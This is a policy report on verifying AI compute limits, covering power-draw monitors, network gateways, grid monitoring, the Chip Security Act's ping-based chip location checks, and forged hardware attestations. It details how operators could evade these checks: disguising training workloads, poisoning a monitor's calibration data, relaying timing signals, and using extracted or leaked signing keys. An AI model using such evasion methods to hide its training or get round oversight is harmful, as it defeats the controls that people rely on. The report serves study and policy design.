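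An operator could also tamper with the recording of declared work. Kimpson used part of this recording to set the monitor's alarm threshold. Adding 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches in that part completely hid one kind of secret training. The monitor still stayed quiet on declared work and caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so an inspector who tested it only on those would have thought it was working. Inspectors would need to watch the operator make the recording and test the monitor on well-disguised training.

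A meter on the whole building would be cheaper than thousands of probes. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the power pattern of training, in which thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. In simulations, five-minute readings were enough to detect at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The strongest disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle. Over a day, the method still detected at least 87% of runs that used this disguise. In small training experiments, disguised runs needed 93% to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

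These figures describe a run that dominates the data centre, with about 90% of the AI equipment's peak power. The simulation also included four smaller background training runs, which had about 1.25% each, and treated them as normal. A hidden workload of 1% would be smaller than any of them.

### What a power meter cannot rule out

Inspectors could compare total energy use with the declared work instead of looking for a pattern. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computing would go undetected even with a perfect meter.

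The energy an operation needs depends on the numbers involved and their format. On an Nvidia A100, a declared operation took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a hidden operation in a less precise format took as little as 0.51. The operator can do the declared work using the least energy, but the inspector has to allow for the most. The difference of 1.09 picojoules per declared operation is enough for two hidden ones.

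Hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. If declared work takes up a share h of the machine's capacity, the most that could be hidden, as a share of the same capacity, is

β = the smaller of 2.14h + 0.26 and 2(1 − h)

The first expression is the energy limit, with 0.26 for uncertainty about an idle chip's power draw. The second is the free time, doubled because the less precise format runs twice as fast. The two are equal when h is 0.42, which gives β = 1.16. The meter then can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared format.

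This limit assumes that everything favours the cheat at once, so real jobs may be unable to reach it. But Kimpson and colleagues constructed a schedule that hid at least 41%. When they gave the inspector every extra power they considered, including the right to rerun declared work under observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. If that share held for the 10,000 GPUs, the operator could perform 10²⁴ hidden operations in about 20 days.

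### Watching the cables and the grid

Inspectors could also monitor the data that chips exchange. Tapping the links between individual chips would reveal the most, but Baker and colleagues calculate that a single tap could fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds. The taps would also require changes to some of the most advanced and secret parts of the hardware.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a gateway on the cables connecting the data centre to the outside world. It would hash everything that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the inspectors, while the operator kept the data. If an inspector later asked about a hash, the operator would have to supply the matching data to a secure facility, which would rerun the job and check the result. The gateway would also scrub details such as the timing of messages, which could otherwise carry a secret signal.

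Nobody has built the gateway. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. The gateway would not detect hidden training, but it would make the trained model harder to take out, since a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each fills 140 gigabytes. An operator could leave the model inside and send out only its answers, but those answers would not match a rerun of the declared model.

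None of these instruments covers a building that the inspectors don't know about. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) examines whether electricity records could reveal such a building. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for strict limits on AI, would let clusters of up to about 16 H100s go unregistered. With cooling, a cluster of that size draws about 26 kilowatts around the clock, about as much as 20 American homes. The 100 GPUs in the example could be split among seven such sites.

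Parshall found that a cluster with its own meter would almost always stand out, because few businesses use so much power so steadily. The power company in British Columbia set a precedent when it compared readings along its lines to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the thefts by more than 80%. A cluster behind the meter of a large factory would be much harder to spot. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios, finding one would take around 30,000 physical inspections a year, about as many as the US workplace safety agency carries out. Location checks on the chips might narrow the search (see "Checking where AI chips are").

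### The comparison with digital rights management

In 2024, the security researcher Chris Rohlf likened hardware controls on AI chips to digital rights management. The comparison holds because both have to restrict the person who has the device. Anderson made much the same complaint about trusted computing in PCs. With AI chips, letting owners override the controls would defeat their purpose.

Chip controls partly avoid a weakness of copy protection. One person who extracts a film can share it with everyone, but a developer who breaks open one AI chip can use only that chip. Ansari considers it implausible that even a government would alter thousands of chips one at a time. Inspectors can also visit a data centre, while a film studio can't search its customers' homes. Ansari therefore argues that chips need to show evidence of tampering, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals and cameras,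 but don't need to resist every attack.

The comparison is stronger for flaws in the design. A software trick that works on one chip works on all chips of that type, and so does a backdoor added at the factory. Baker and colleagues call hardware security's record "mixed at best" and note that manufacturers often can't repair such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors can replace probes and meters without touching the AI chips, which is a good reason to prefer them. The section "What happens when attestations are forged" covers what happens when someone obtains a signing key.

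Lennart Heim helped write both RAND's 2024 report and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. He, Anderljung and Belfield also warn, in a passage quoted by Ansari, that "intrusive compute governance measures risk infringing on civil liberties". They add that central control of computing could entrench existing inequalities of power. Baker and colleagues respond to such concerns by limiting their proposal to the use of thousands of chips for several months, and by suggesting that several parties should have to approve any enforcement.

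They also describe a scheme in which the operator's own chips would issue the licences. Inspectors would monitor the connections to those chips, so they would learn of every renewal but could not refuse one. This seems a sensible default for a treaty whose members want to check on each other without being able to switch off each other's data centres.

### Who would hold the keys

If inspectors relied on the security features in today's chips, they would be using Nvidia's keys to verify Nvidia's chips. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to accept an American company's signature as proof of what an American data centre was doing.

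FlexHEG's designers propose opening the guarantee processor to public examination. They recommend building it on OpenTitan or Caliptra, two published designs for a root of trust. Any government could then check the circuit for backdoors, and any chipmaker could use it.

Publishing a chip's design doesn't prove that the factory followed it. Baker and colleagues propose taking a random sample of chips apart layer by layer and comparing them with the design. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and others that found no single technique sufficient against a highly capable adversary. Their own gateway avoids this problem because it has no processor that both sides must trust. A passive splitter divides the light from the optical cable that carries the hashes, so the operator can see exactly what the inspector receives but can't alter it.

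An open design also doesn't settle who signs the firmware and the licences. Baker and colleagues suggest that the manufacturer could hand this authority to an inspector by revoking its own key. Petrie and colleagues would require all, or a majority, of a group of governments to approve a licence. If five governments share control and all must agree, any one of them can let the others' licences lapse. If only three must agree, an alliance of three can shut down the other two. Shared keys keep any one company or country from having sole control, but who can coerce whom still depends on the voting rule. Ansari expects countries that import their chips to resist remote shutdown for this reason.

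### Other chipmakers, universities and open models

A rule that required flexHEG in every AI chip would favour companies that could afford to redesign their products. Open designs would lower the cost for newcomers, who would still need inspectors to approve the finished chip. Outside instruments put manufacturers on a more equal footing, because a current probe can be clamped to any chip's power cable. But the 2026 experiments used only Nvidia GPUs, so a competitor would have to wait for someone to test its hardware or pay for the tests itself.

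The effect on universities depends mostly on the threshold. They would rarely use thousands of chips for months, so the threshold Baker and colleagues propose would exempt nearly all of them. The draft treaty's threshold is 16 H100s, which is only two ordinary servers, so many university clusters would have to register.

A university above the threshold might struggle to pass these checks even if it had nothing to hide. Kimpson's monitor needs a recording of every kind of permitted work, and its alarm was on 99.8% of the time when the GPU ran undeclared non-AI programs. A company that serves one model all day could easily supply the recordings, but a research cluster may often run something new. Baker and colleagues suggest checking that training code has the usual structure of gradient descent, the standard method for adjusting weights. A researcher who invented a different method would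 fail that check. Modified versions of Android can likewise fail device attestation because they are different, even if they are harmless.

Open-weight models raise another difficulty. One check that Baker and colleagues list is whether any model in large-scale use has a declared training history. A developer who downloads an open model may have no certificate for it, especially if strangers have modified it several times. Ansari adds that people can strip out or forge the records that accompany published weights. A strict rule would push companies towards models from large developers who could document every step. Inspectors could avoid this by accepting listed models published before the rule took effect and requiring a history only for later training above the threshold.

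### Trade secrets and users' data

The logs behind a workload certificate could reveal a company's code, data and weights, which are among its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues propose keeping the logs inside a TEE or a cluster that both sides guard, and releasing only a short result. If each of 3,200 checks produced one bit, for pass or fail, the inspectors would receive 400 bytes in total. That is far too little to contain a model, provided that no other data can get out.

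Instruments can also leak secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used similar physical measurements to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. In their own tests, Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the current ten million times a second, but reducing this to about 39,000 hardly affected the classifier. An agreement could therefore require slower probes, which would probably reveal less to a spy. The meter for a whole building needs only two readings a second.

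Ordinary users have more to lose from recomputation. To rerun a request, the operator must keep it, and Cankaya and colleagues assume that operators will store everything that passes through the gateway for as long as the agreement requires. Apple promises that its Private Cloud Compute deletes each request after answering it. An operator can't do both, so recomputation would require Ben's medical letter to stay on file in case an inspector asked for it.

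A treaty that limited only training could exempt users' private requests from storage, but then an operator could label hidden work as private conversations. Inspectors could instead have a random sample of requests rerun immediately inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and let the operator delete the text once the rerun was finished. That would protect users better, but inspectors would again have to trust the hardware, which the outside checks don't require.

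## Checking where AI chips are: the Chip Security Act and Nvidia

Knowing where the world's AI chips are would help inspectors find hidden data centres. The United States wants this information for a more immediate purpose, to enforce its export controls. These restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China and several other countries, but buyers elsewhere can pass the chips on. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress since May 2025, would require checks that exported chips have not gone somewhere forbidden. As of December 2026, it was closer to becoming law than any other proposal for having AI chips report information.

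CNAS (2024) noted that neither exporters nor the US Department of Commerce could reliably tell who held a chip after export. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes the usual route, in which a shell company in an unrestricted country buys the chips and smugglers take them onward. It cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia within six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

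### How a timed signal limits distance

Satellite positioning is a poor way to locate a chip. GPS signals are too weak to get through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, compares the alternatives and describes timed signals as the most promising, which rely on the fact that nothing travels faster than light.

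Suppose a company in Johor, in southern Malaysia, buys some AI chips. The organisation that checks on them keeps a "landmark server" at a known address in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometres away. The server sends a chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its private key and returns it, and the server stops the clock and checks the signature. If the round trip takes a time t, the signal cannot have covered more than ct in total, where c is the speed of light. The chip's distance d from the server therefore has a limit:

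d ≤ ct ÷ 2

Real signals are slower than this. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second instead of 300,000, and the cable to Johor might be 400 kilometres long, so the journey there and back takes 4 milliseconds. If network equipment and the chip's signature add another 2, the server measures 6 milliseconds and calculates

300,000 km/s × 0.006 s ÷ 2 = 900 km

Hainan, the large island at China's southern tip, is about 1,900 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so the chip is not there or on the Chinese mainland. The server can't tell that the chip is in Johor, since Singapore and much of Sumatra are also within 900 kilometres. (It uses the full speed of light because a smuggler might send the signal partly by radio, which is faster than fibre.)

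| Shortest round trip | Greatest possible distance from Kuala Lumpur | Could the chip be in Hainan or mainland China? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 150 km | No |
| 6 ms | 900 km | No |
| 12 ms | 1,800 km | No |
| 15 ms | 2,250 km | Possibly |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | Possibly |

A slow reply proves very little, because the network may be congested or the owner may be delaying the reply on purpose. The server should therefore measure the reply time several times and use the shortest.

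But nobody can make the signal arrive early. If smugglers move the chip to Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, and leave a computer in Johor to forward the messages, the reply still takes at least 17 milliseconds. The chip can't sign the reply in advance because it doesn't yet have the random number. Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never nearer, so the server has to be close to where the chip is supposed to be. A server in Shenzhen couldn't confirm that a chip was far away, because a smuggled chip nearby could delay its reply.

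The timing shows where the key is, which may not be where the chip is. If smugglers extract the key from the chip, they can put a copy on an ordinary computer in Johor, which will respond within 6 milliseconds while the chip works in Shenzhen (see "What happens when attestations are forged"). Someone who takes over the landmark server can also report any times they like.

Precision is a problem near a border. Hanoi is only about 135 kilometres from China, so even a server in Hanoi would need an answer within 0.9 milliseconds. A chip that takes 5 milliseconds to sign would always miss that. The server could subtract the signing time s and use

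d ≤ c(t − s) ÷ 2

but this is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. If the smugglers got the signing time down from 5 milliseconds to 3, the chip could be 300 kilometres farther away than the server calculated.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

Republican Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version on 15 May. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the original bill covered two classes of high-performance chip under US export rules and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow looser export controls, with larger and faster shipments to more countries.

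The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version on 26 March 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). The vote was 42 to 0, as wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act* records. In June, Huizenga offered a similar text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). It would let the Commerce Department choose among several kinds of "chip security mechanism", including these:

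- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site
- periodic attestations by an American company, or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server, which the bill calls "ping-based location verification"

The second item uses "attestation" in the everyday sense of a formal statement by a person or company. An American cloud provider could vouch for its own data centre in Malaysia if it kept continuous and secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. Commerce could also apply different rules to different regions and companies. The law could therefore take full effect even if no chips produced signed attestations.

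The amendment gives Commerce a series of deadlines. If the president signed it on 31 December 2026, they would fall as follows.

| Step | Time after signing | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce recommends mechanisms to Congress | 210 days | 29 July 2027 |
| Commerce proposes regulations | 270 days | 27 September 2027 |
| Checks become compulsory for exported chips | One year | 31 December 2027 |
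| Commerce finishes its first review of stronger mechanisms | Two years | 31 December 2028 |
| Commerce may require mechanisms from that review | Two years after the review | End of 2030 |

Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that these periods are far too long given how quickly AI is developing, and writes that the bill originally had shorter ones. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic" because an operator who knows when the auditors are coming can move things before they arrive. Commerce could fix this by ordering surprise visits, which the wording permits but does not require.

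The March and June texts differ in a potentially important way. The committee's March version, as Rehman quotes it, required reliable verification "to the maximum extent practicable". The June amendment requires it to the extent consistent with Commerce's recommendations, so the department could limit the requirement by recommending little.

The Chip Security Act would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip abroad, including its location and current user, and require anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips to supply the details. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not been diverted, Commerce could also require a report, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. This suits timed signals, because a slow reply fails to confirm a chip's location but does not show that the chip was diverted. Commerce could waive the rules if they put American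 chipmakers at an undue disadvantage against foreign competitors, but it would have to send Congress a detailed justification 30 days beforehand.

### Its place in the defence bill

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, so sponsors often try to attach other bills to it. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported on 15 July that the Senate's version would include the Chip Security Act and two related bills. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of the most advanced chips to China, and the MATCH Act would restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

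Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, first supported the measures on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). He was the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed, Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backed all three bills, wanted every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

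The text of the defence bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), appeared on 8 December and still needed votes in both chambers. *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), by the Russian news agency RIA Novosti, reports that the bill would cap shipments of certain chips to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to users in the United States. It would also require Commerce to refuse every licence to export the most advanced chips to companies in countries such as China, Russia and Iran, according to the report. RIA Novosti does not mention location checks, which the December text may treat differently from the June amendment.

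### Leads for investigators

In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, published *Tracking AI Chips*, the most thorough assessment of the idea so far. They judged each method by whether its result can be verified, how accurate and secure it is, and how easy it is to repeat. They rated timed signals and physical inspections highest, ahead of inventory software, video inspections, other ways of locating a chip, and having owners mail chips in for inspection. They recommend a central system of timed signals, with inspectors to follow up suspicious results.

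CSET expects the cost to be "feasible but non-trivial". Timed signals are cheaper than inspections and scale better. If, hypothetically, each inspection cost $10,000, visiting 500 data centres four times a year would cost $20 million, and visiting 1,000 would cost $40 million. A landmark server in Kuala Lumpur can check every chip in the region, and would cost about the same to run for 20,000 chips as for 10,000.

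CSET expects a fairly modest benefit from location checks. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but CSET thinks their serious shortcomings have received too little attention. One difficulty is that a chip may fail to reply for many innocent reasons. Suppose Commerce monitors a million exported chips, and smugglers have taken 10,000 of them, none of which reply. If 2% of the other 990,000 also miss a check because of repairs or network faults, the system flags 29,800 chips, about two thirds of which were never smuggled.

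Grouping the results by buyer makes it much easier to spot chips that may have been moved. At the same 2% rate, an honest company with 2,000 chips would normally have about 40 not responding. If all 2,000 stop responding, someone has probably moved them or the building has lost its connection, and an inspector can find out which. CSET's plan keeps inspections for this reason. Inspections also cover data centres that deliberately have no outside connection, which timed signals can't reach.

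An inspector could bring a small landmark server to the site and have each chip sign a random number. That would expose dummy or borrowed chips, because their keys wouldn't match the record. It would also detect a copied key being used on a nearby computer, if the inspector connected directly to each chip.

Even a perfect location check can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing from the data centre in Johor over the internet, and every chip there will still pass the check. Faisal reports that the AI Overwatch Act deals with remote rental separately. Preventing such rental would require checks on customers or on the work the chips do, which are much more intrusive.

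CSET also recommends making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales, because errors could otherwise enter the record each time a chip is sold. It says an independent organisation certified by Commerce should operate the servers, because others have conflicts of interest. For example, a chipmaker that runs its own checks may lose sales if it finds smuggled chips. CSET would let companies choose their own methods at first, then have Commerce decide after a trial period whether to require a particular one. The June amendment allows this approach but doesn't require an independent operator.

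### Whether the checks are feasible

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, gave MIT Technology Review a different account in an interview on 12 November, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that the company could implement the measures, and described their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm his account. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible,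 Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that Nvidia had never said this in public.

Foster has an interest in the answer, and a remembered conversation is weak evidence, but other evidence points the same way. According to Transformer, Nvidia says its GPUs can already collect the timing data. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) notes that delay-based checks have been demonstrated on Nvidia's H100. The H100 can also sign a random number with its built-in keys, so it needs no new hardware for that step.

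The two sides may partly mean different things by "feasible". Sending timed signals to chips in cooperative data centres is clearly possible. It is harder to build a system that a well-funded smuggler can't cheat, keep it working on hundreds of thousands of chips with different owners, and have it ready within a year. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that the bill doesn't match the complex ways companies build, deploy and move chips. That is a reasonable objection to relying on technical checks alone, but the bill also allows audits and company statements, which need no new technology.

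Nvidia has built something similar called Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. Customers can use the software to monitor their chips' performance across several data centres. It could also indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not discuss whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia went further, announcing that it would require certain overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips were (IANS, *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, 2026). Faisal identifies these providers as "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. They would have to adopt Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US government audits. The announcement came days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify to Congress (Dille, *Nvidia announces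 expanded export control and national security programs*, 2026). At the hearing on 3 December, Huang acknowledged that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China.

This makes it hard to argue that no location check is feasible, but it doesn't show that Fleet Intelligence would catch a determined smuggler. A shell company that buys servers through a distributor and then ships them to Shenzhen might never install the software. Nvidia's rule therefore depends on Nvidia knowing its customers, which was the original problem.

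### The H20 and the fear of backdoors

The bill had an effect in China before its checks existed. On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, a less powerful chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and asserted that American experts considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 had either function.

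Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoors and published a longer statement a few days later. Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a page by supporters of the bill, quotes Nvidia's slogan, "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." Nvidia argued that a control built into the hardware, beyond the owner's reach, would be a permanent vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. It contrasted this with features such as "find my phone", which are optional software that the user controls.

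The distinction is useful, but Nvidia's later rule makes it less clear. A cloud provider in Malaysia must install Fleet Intelligence to do business with Nvidia and has few other suppliers, so it has much less choice than a customer who installs the software to monitor overheating chips. Schoen made a similar argument about PCs in 2003, when vendors said that nobody had to send an attestation.

A timed check only makes the chip sign a number. It gives nobody access to the chip's data or control of its work, so it isn't a backdoor in the usual sense. But it is hard for the buyer to confirm that the software does nothing else. Publishing the source code would help, as it does for AI services, but a Chinese or Indian buyer would still depend on an American company's firmware and on keys that the company installed.

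Foreign governments may also dislike the record. It would list every covered chip with its location and user, giving the United States fairly detailed information about other countries' AI capacity, including that of their public agencies. Anyone who hacked the record would get the same information. The June amendment would apply only to chips abroad, so the record would not cover American data centres. European users of digital identity apps make a similar complaint about depending on American phone companies.

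*Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported Beijing's objections to the wider package in July, when the three bills were about to be added to the defence bill. Buyers who share Beijing's suspicions could switch to chips without location checks, probably Chinese ones. The amendment's waiver is partly meant for this case, and Commerce would have to assess foreign competitors every year.

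### How a location check could grow

Many critics worry more about what might follow the first version of the checks than about that version itself. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* considers it very possible that policymakers will later require kill switches. It cites RAND's proposal for chips that need a renewable licence and CNAS's proposal for on-chip governance. IAPS, which supports location checks, wrote in 2024 that regulators might eventually lock down chips in restricted places, or throttle some of their capabilities remotely, once other mechanisms made this possible.

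How easily a check can expand to other uses depends on how it works. A single-purpose check would establish only one fact, such as whether a chip is outside China. CNAS (2025) recommended a check close to this, using software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. General reporting software collects many kinds of data, and its operator can decide later how to use them.

| | Single-purpose check | General reporting |
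|---|---|---|
| What the chip sends | A signed random number | Also its software, performance and current work |
| What the checker learns | The chip is within a certain distance | Much of what the owner uses it for |
| What it takes to add a purpose | New software on every chip | A new use for data that already arrives |

The third row matters most for buyers. If a government wanted to use signed random numbers to limit AI training, it would first have to get new software onto the chips, which would give owners a chance to notice and object. With general reporting, it might only have to ask the operator for another column of data. Fleet Intelligence is closer to the general kind, because Nvidia built it to monitor performance.

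Even a single-purpose check creates some of what a broader system needs. Chips have to stay reachable, owners get used to responding to checks, and a government office acquires a list of the chips. But chipmakers already have the most dangerous power. Nvidia signs the firmware its chips accept, so it could in principle distribute an update that slows them down, whether or not Congress passes the Act. The Act would mainly change the legal and political pressure on Nvidia to use that power.

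The June amendment does not direct Commerce to require anything that might hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. The amendment also does not direct Commerce to require location checks that need physical changes to hardware, or checks on chips not designed or marketed for AI data centres. For any stronger mechanisms later, Commerce would have to prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

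The Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors, kill switches and spyware, but the wording of the June amendment is weaker. Under the amendment, nothing in the section may be construed "to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch. The Act therefore can't be read as an order to install one, but this wording does not clearly bar Commerce from requiring one under another law. The amendment also preserves Commerce's other enforcement powers. The later reviews must examine ways of preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of the chips, which goes well beyond locating them.

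Congress could close much of this gap with a direct prohibition. It could also have an independent operator run the landmark servers and report to Commerce only the chips that had not confirmed their location. Commerce would then lack a complete record of chips and users, which investigators would probably find valuable.

The limit on hardware changes reassures buyers that nobody will build a new control into their chips, but it also leaves the check dependent on the keys and defences that the chips already have. As RAND warned about the H100, those defences do not stop physical attacks, and a smuggler with many stolen chips has plenty of time to try one.

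## What happens when attestations are forged

Fraudsters already forge phone attestations, and in 2025 researchers showed that they could forge attestations from the servers that run AI services. The forgers used a genuine signing key that had leaked or that they had extracted, or they presented a genuine report as if it described a different machine. Neither method required breaking the mathematics of digital signatures. The harm depends largely on what a forgery costs to repeat and on who has the machine.

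### Leaked phone keys

Google gives phone manufacturers attestation keys to install at the factory. *Trust but verify attestation with revocation* (Barnes and Willden, 2019) calls them "batch" keys because many phones share each one. Sharing prevents a key from identifying a single owner. Google's compatibility rules, which Unplugged reproduces, suggest using one key for up to 100,000 phones of the same model.

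Sharing also makes a leak serious, because anyone with a copy of the key can make another device pass as one of the 100,000. A bank sees the same valid signature either way. A-SIT Plus' *Leaked Keyboxes* notes that the false reports keep working until Google revokes the key. Google forbids manufacturers from leaving these keys unprotected on phones they sell, but it can't fully automate the check, so it relies partly on manufacturers' assurances and on audits.

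Google publishes a list of revoked keys for banks and other relying parties to check. Suppose fraudsters use one leaked key on 500 devices, and 100,000 honest owners' phones share that key. Revoking it would make both groups of devices fail attestation, but until Google does so, the fraudsters can keep using it.

In 2019, Barnes and Willden wrote that Google must revoke compromised keys "immediately". Google now says leaked keys are "always eligible" for revocation, typically within several days of discovery, but it usually waits if the affected phones can securely get new keys, and it considers how many people a revocation would hurt. Bires explained in *Upgrading Android Attestation* (2022) that revocation can have "a large impact on the consumer" because more and more services depend on attestation. That dependence also makes a leaked key more valuable to a fraudster, so revoking a key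 and leaving it valid both do more harm as attestation spreads.

The "several days" also count only from when Google discovers the leak, which may be long after fraudsters do. Licel's *The Device Passes Attestation. The Attacker Says Thanks* (2026) claims that leaked keys now in circulation pass Google's checks, and that Licel spots misused keys two months early on average. Licel sells this information, so the figure deserves some caution.

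Google may have revoked trust in some older Pixel phones whose owners had done nothing wrong. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported in February that unmodified Pixel 4 phones had lost their certification and could no longer make contactless payments, and that resetting them didn't help. A volunteer expert on Google's forum alleged that Google had revoked the phones' cryptographic trust over severe security problems. A support agent blamed an unfixable bug affecting 17,000 users, and another support reply cited stricter payment rules and offered €95 off a new Pixel. Google's requirement for recent security updates could explain why a phone lost the strong verdict, but not why it lost its certification. Whatever the cause, the owners had no way to repair their phones.

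### Keys that Google can replace

Google's long-term solution is to stop installing shared keys. Under Remote Key Provisioning, each phone creates its own permanent key pair, and the manufacturer sends Google only the public half. The phone later generates new attestation keys, which Google certifies. Bires wrote that the certificates would generally last up to two months and that the phone would use a different key for each app.

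Google can then revoke one phone's key without affecting anyone else's. It can also stop certifying phones that run compromised software and start again once they are repaired. To protect privacy, Google separates the server that identifies the phone from the attestation keys it certifies. This resembles the Privacy CA that the PC industry designed in 2002, and it likewise depends on the intermediary keeping its records separate. Under this scheme, every phone also has to go back to Google regularly to stay trusted.

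Phones that launch with Android 16 support only remote key provisioning, and Google says key leaks affect only the older system of factory keys. In 2026 Google also replaced the root certificate at the top of the chain. Bayton reports that remotely provisioned phones have used only the new root since 10 April. Older phones with factory keys can't switch, so the dilemma over shared keys will last as long as services keep accepting those phones.

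In October 2026, the cryptocurrency wallet maker Keystone announced that an attacker had broken into its website and obtained the key that its devices use to prove they are genuine (The Hacker News, *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key*, 2026). Keystone writes the key permanently into each device, so it decided to destroy 18,835 unsold ones. It warned customers that any device with the old key received after 20 October might be counterfeit even if it passed the check. The attacker did not need physical access to a wallet, because Keystone kept a copy of the key where it could be reached through the website. The security of AI chips with permanent keys would likewise depend on how well the manufacturer guarded its own records.

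### What the 2025 studies found

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in servers. All three assumed an attacker with physical access to the server. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, and Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and Birmingham, worked on servers with an older type of memory. Intel (2025) accepted that both could expose its attestation keys. TEE.fail, by the WireTap team, extended the results to current servers and all three main vendors.

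| Vendor | What TEE.fail made possible |
|---|---|
| Intel | Extracting the key that signs attestation reports, after which even another company's computer could pass as a protected Intel server |
| AMD | Extracting secret keys that programs kept inside the protected area |
| Nvidia | Using a valid report from someone else's GPU, so that AI work could run unprotected while the user saw a successful check |

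Some of the machines were fully updated and had trusted status (The Hacker News, 2025), so a customer who insisted on the latest software would still have been fooled. The attacker also needed control of the server's operating system, which its owner already has. The equipment cost less than $1,000 and one version fitted in a briefcase, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025).

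The researchers tried the attack on their own copies of several real services, including Secret Network, a blockchain that let strangers contribute servers because attestation was supposed to make the owners' honesty irrelevant. After learning of WireTap, Secret Network guarded against forgery by restricting itself to a list of known operators and accepting no new ones. Any system that relies on attestation to let strangers in may have to choose between risking forgery and excluding them.

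Meta told Goodin that WhatsApp had extra protections to stop such an attacker from impersonating its servers. It didn't dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the AMD hardware WhatsApp uses.

### Outside the threat model

Intel and AMD both answered that physical attacks of this kind were never in their threat models, the lists of attacks their products are meant to withstand. AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigation. Intel said in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the study did not change its position, and it had already declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM in the public catalogue of security flaws. Nvidia said that physical controls, along with protections such as Intel's, reduced the risk to its GPUs.

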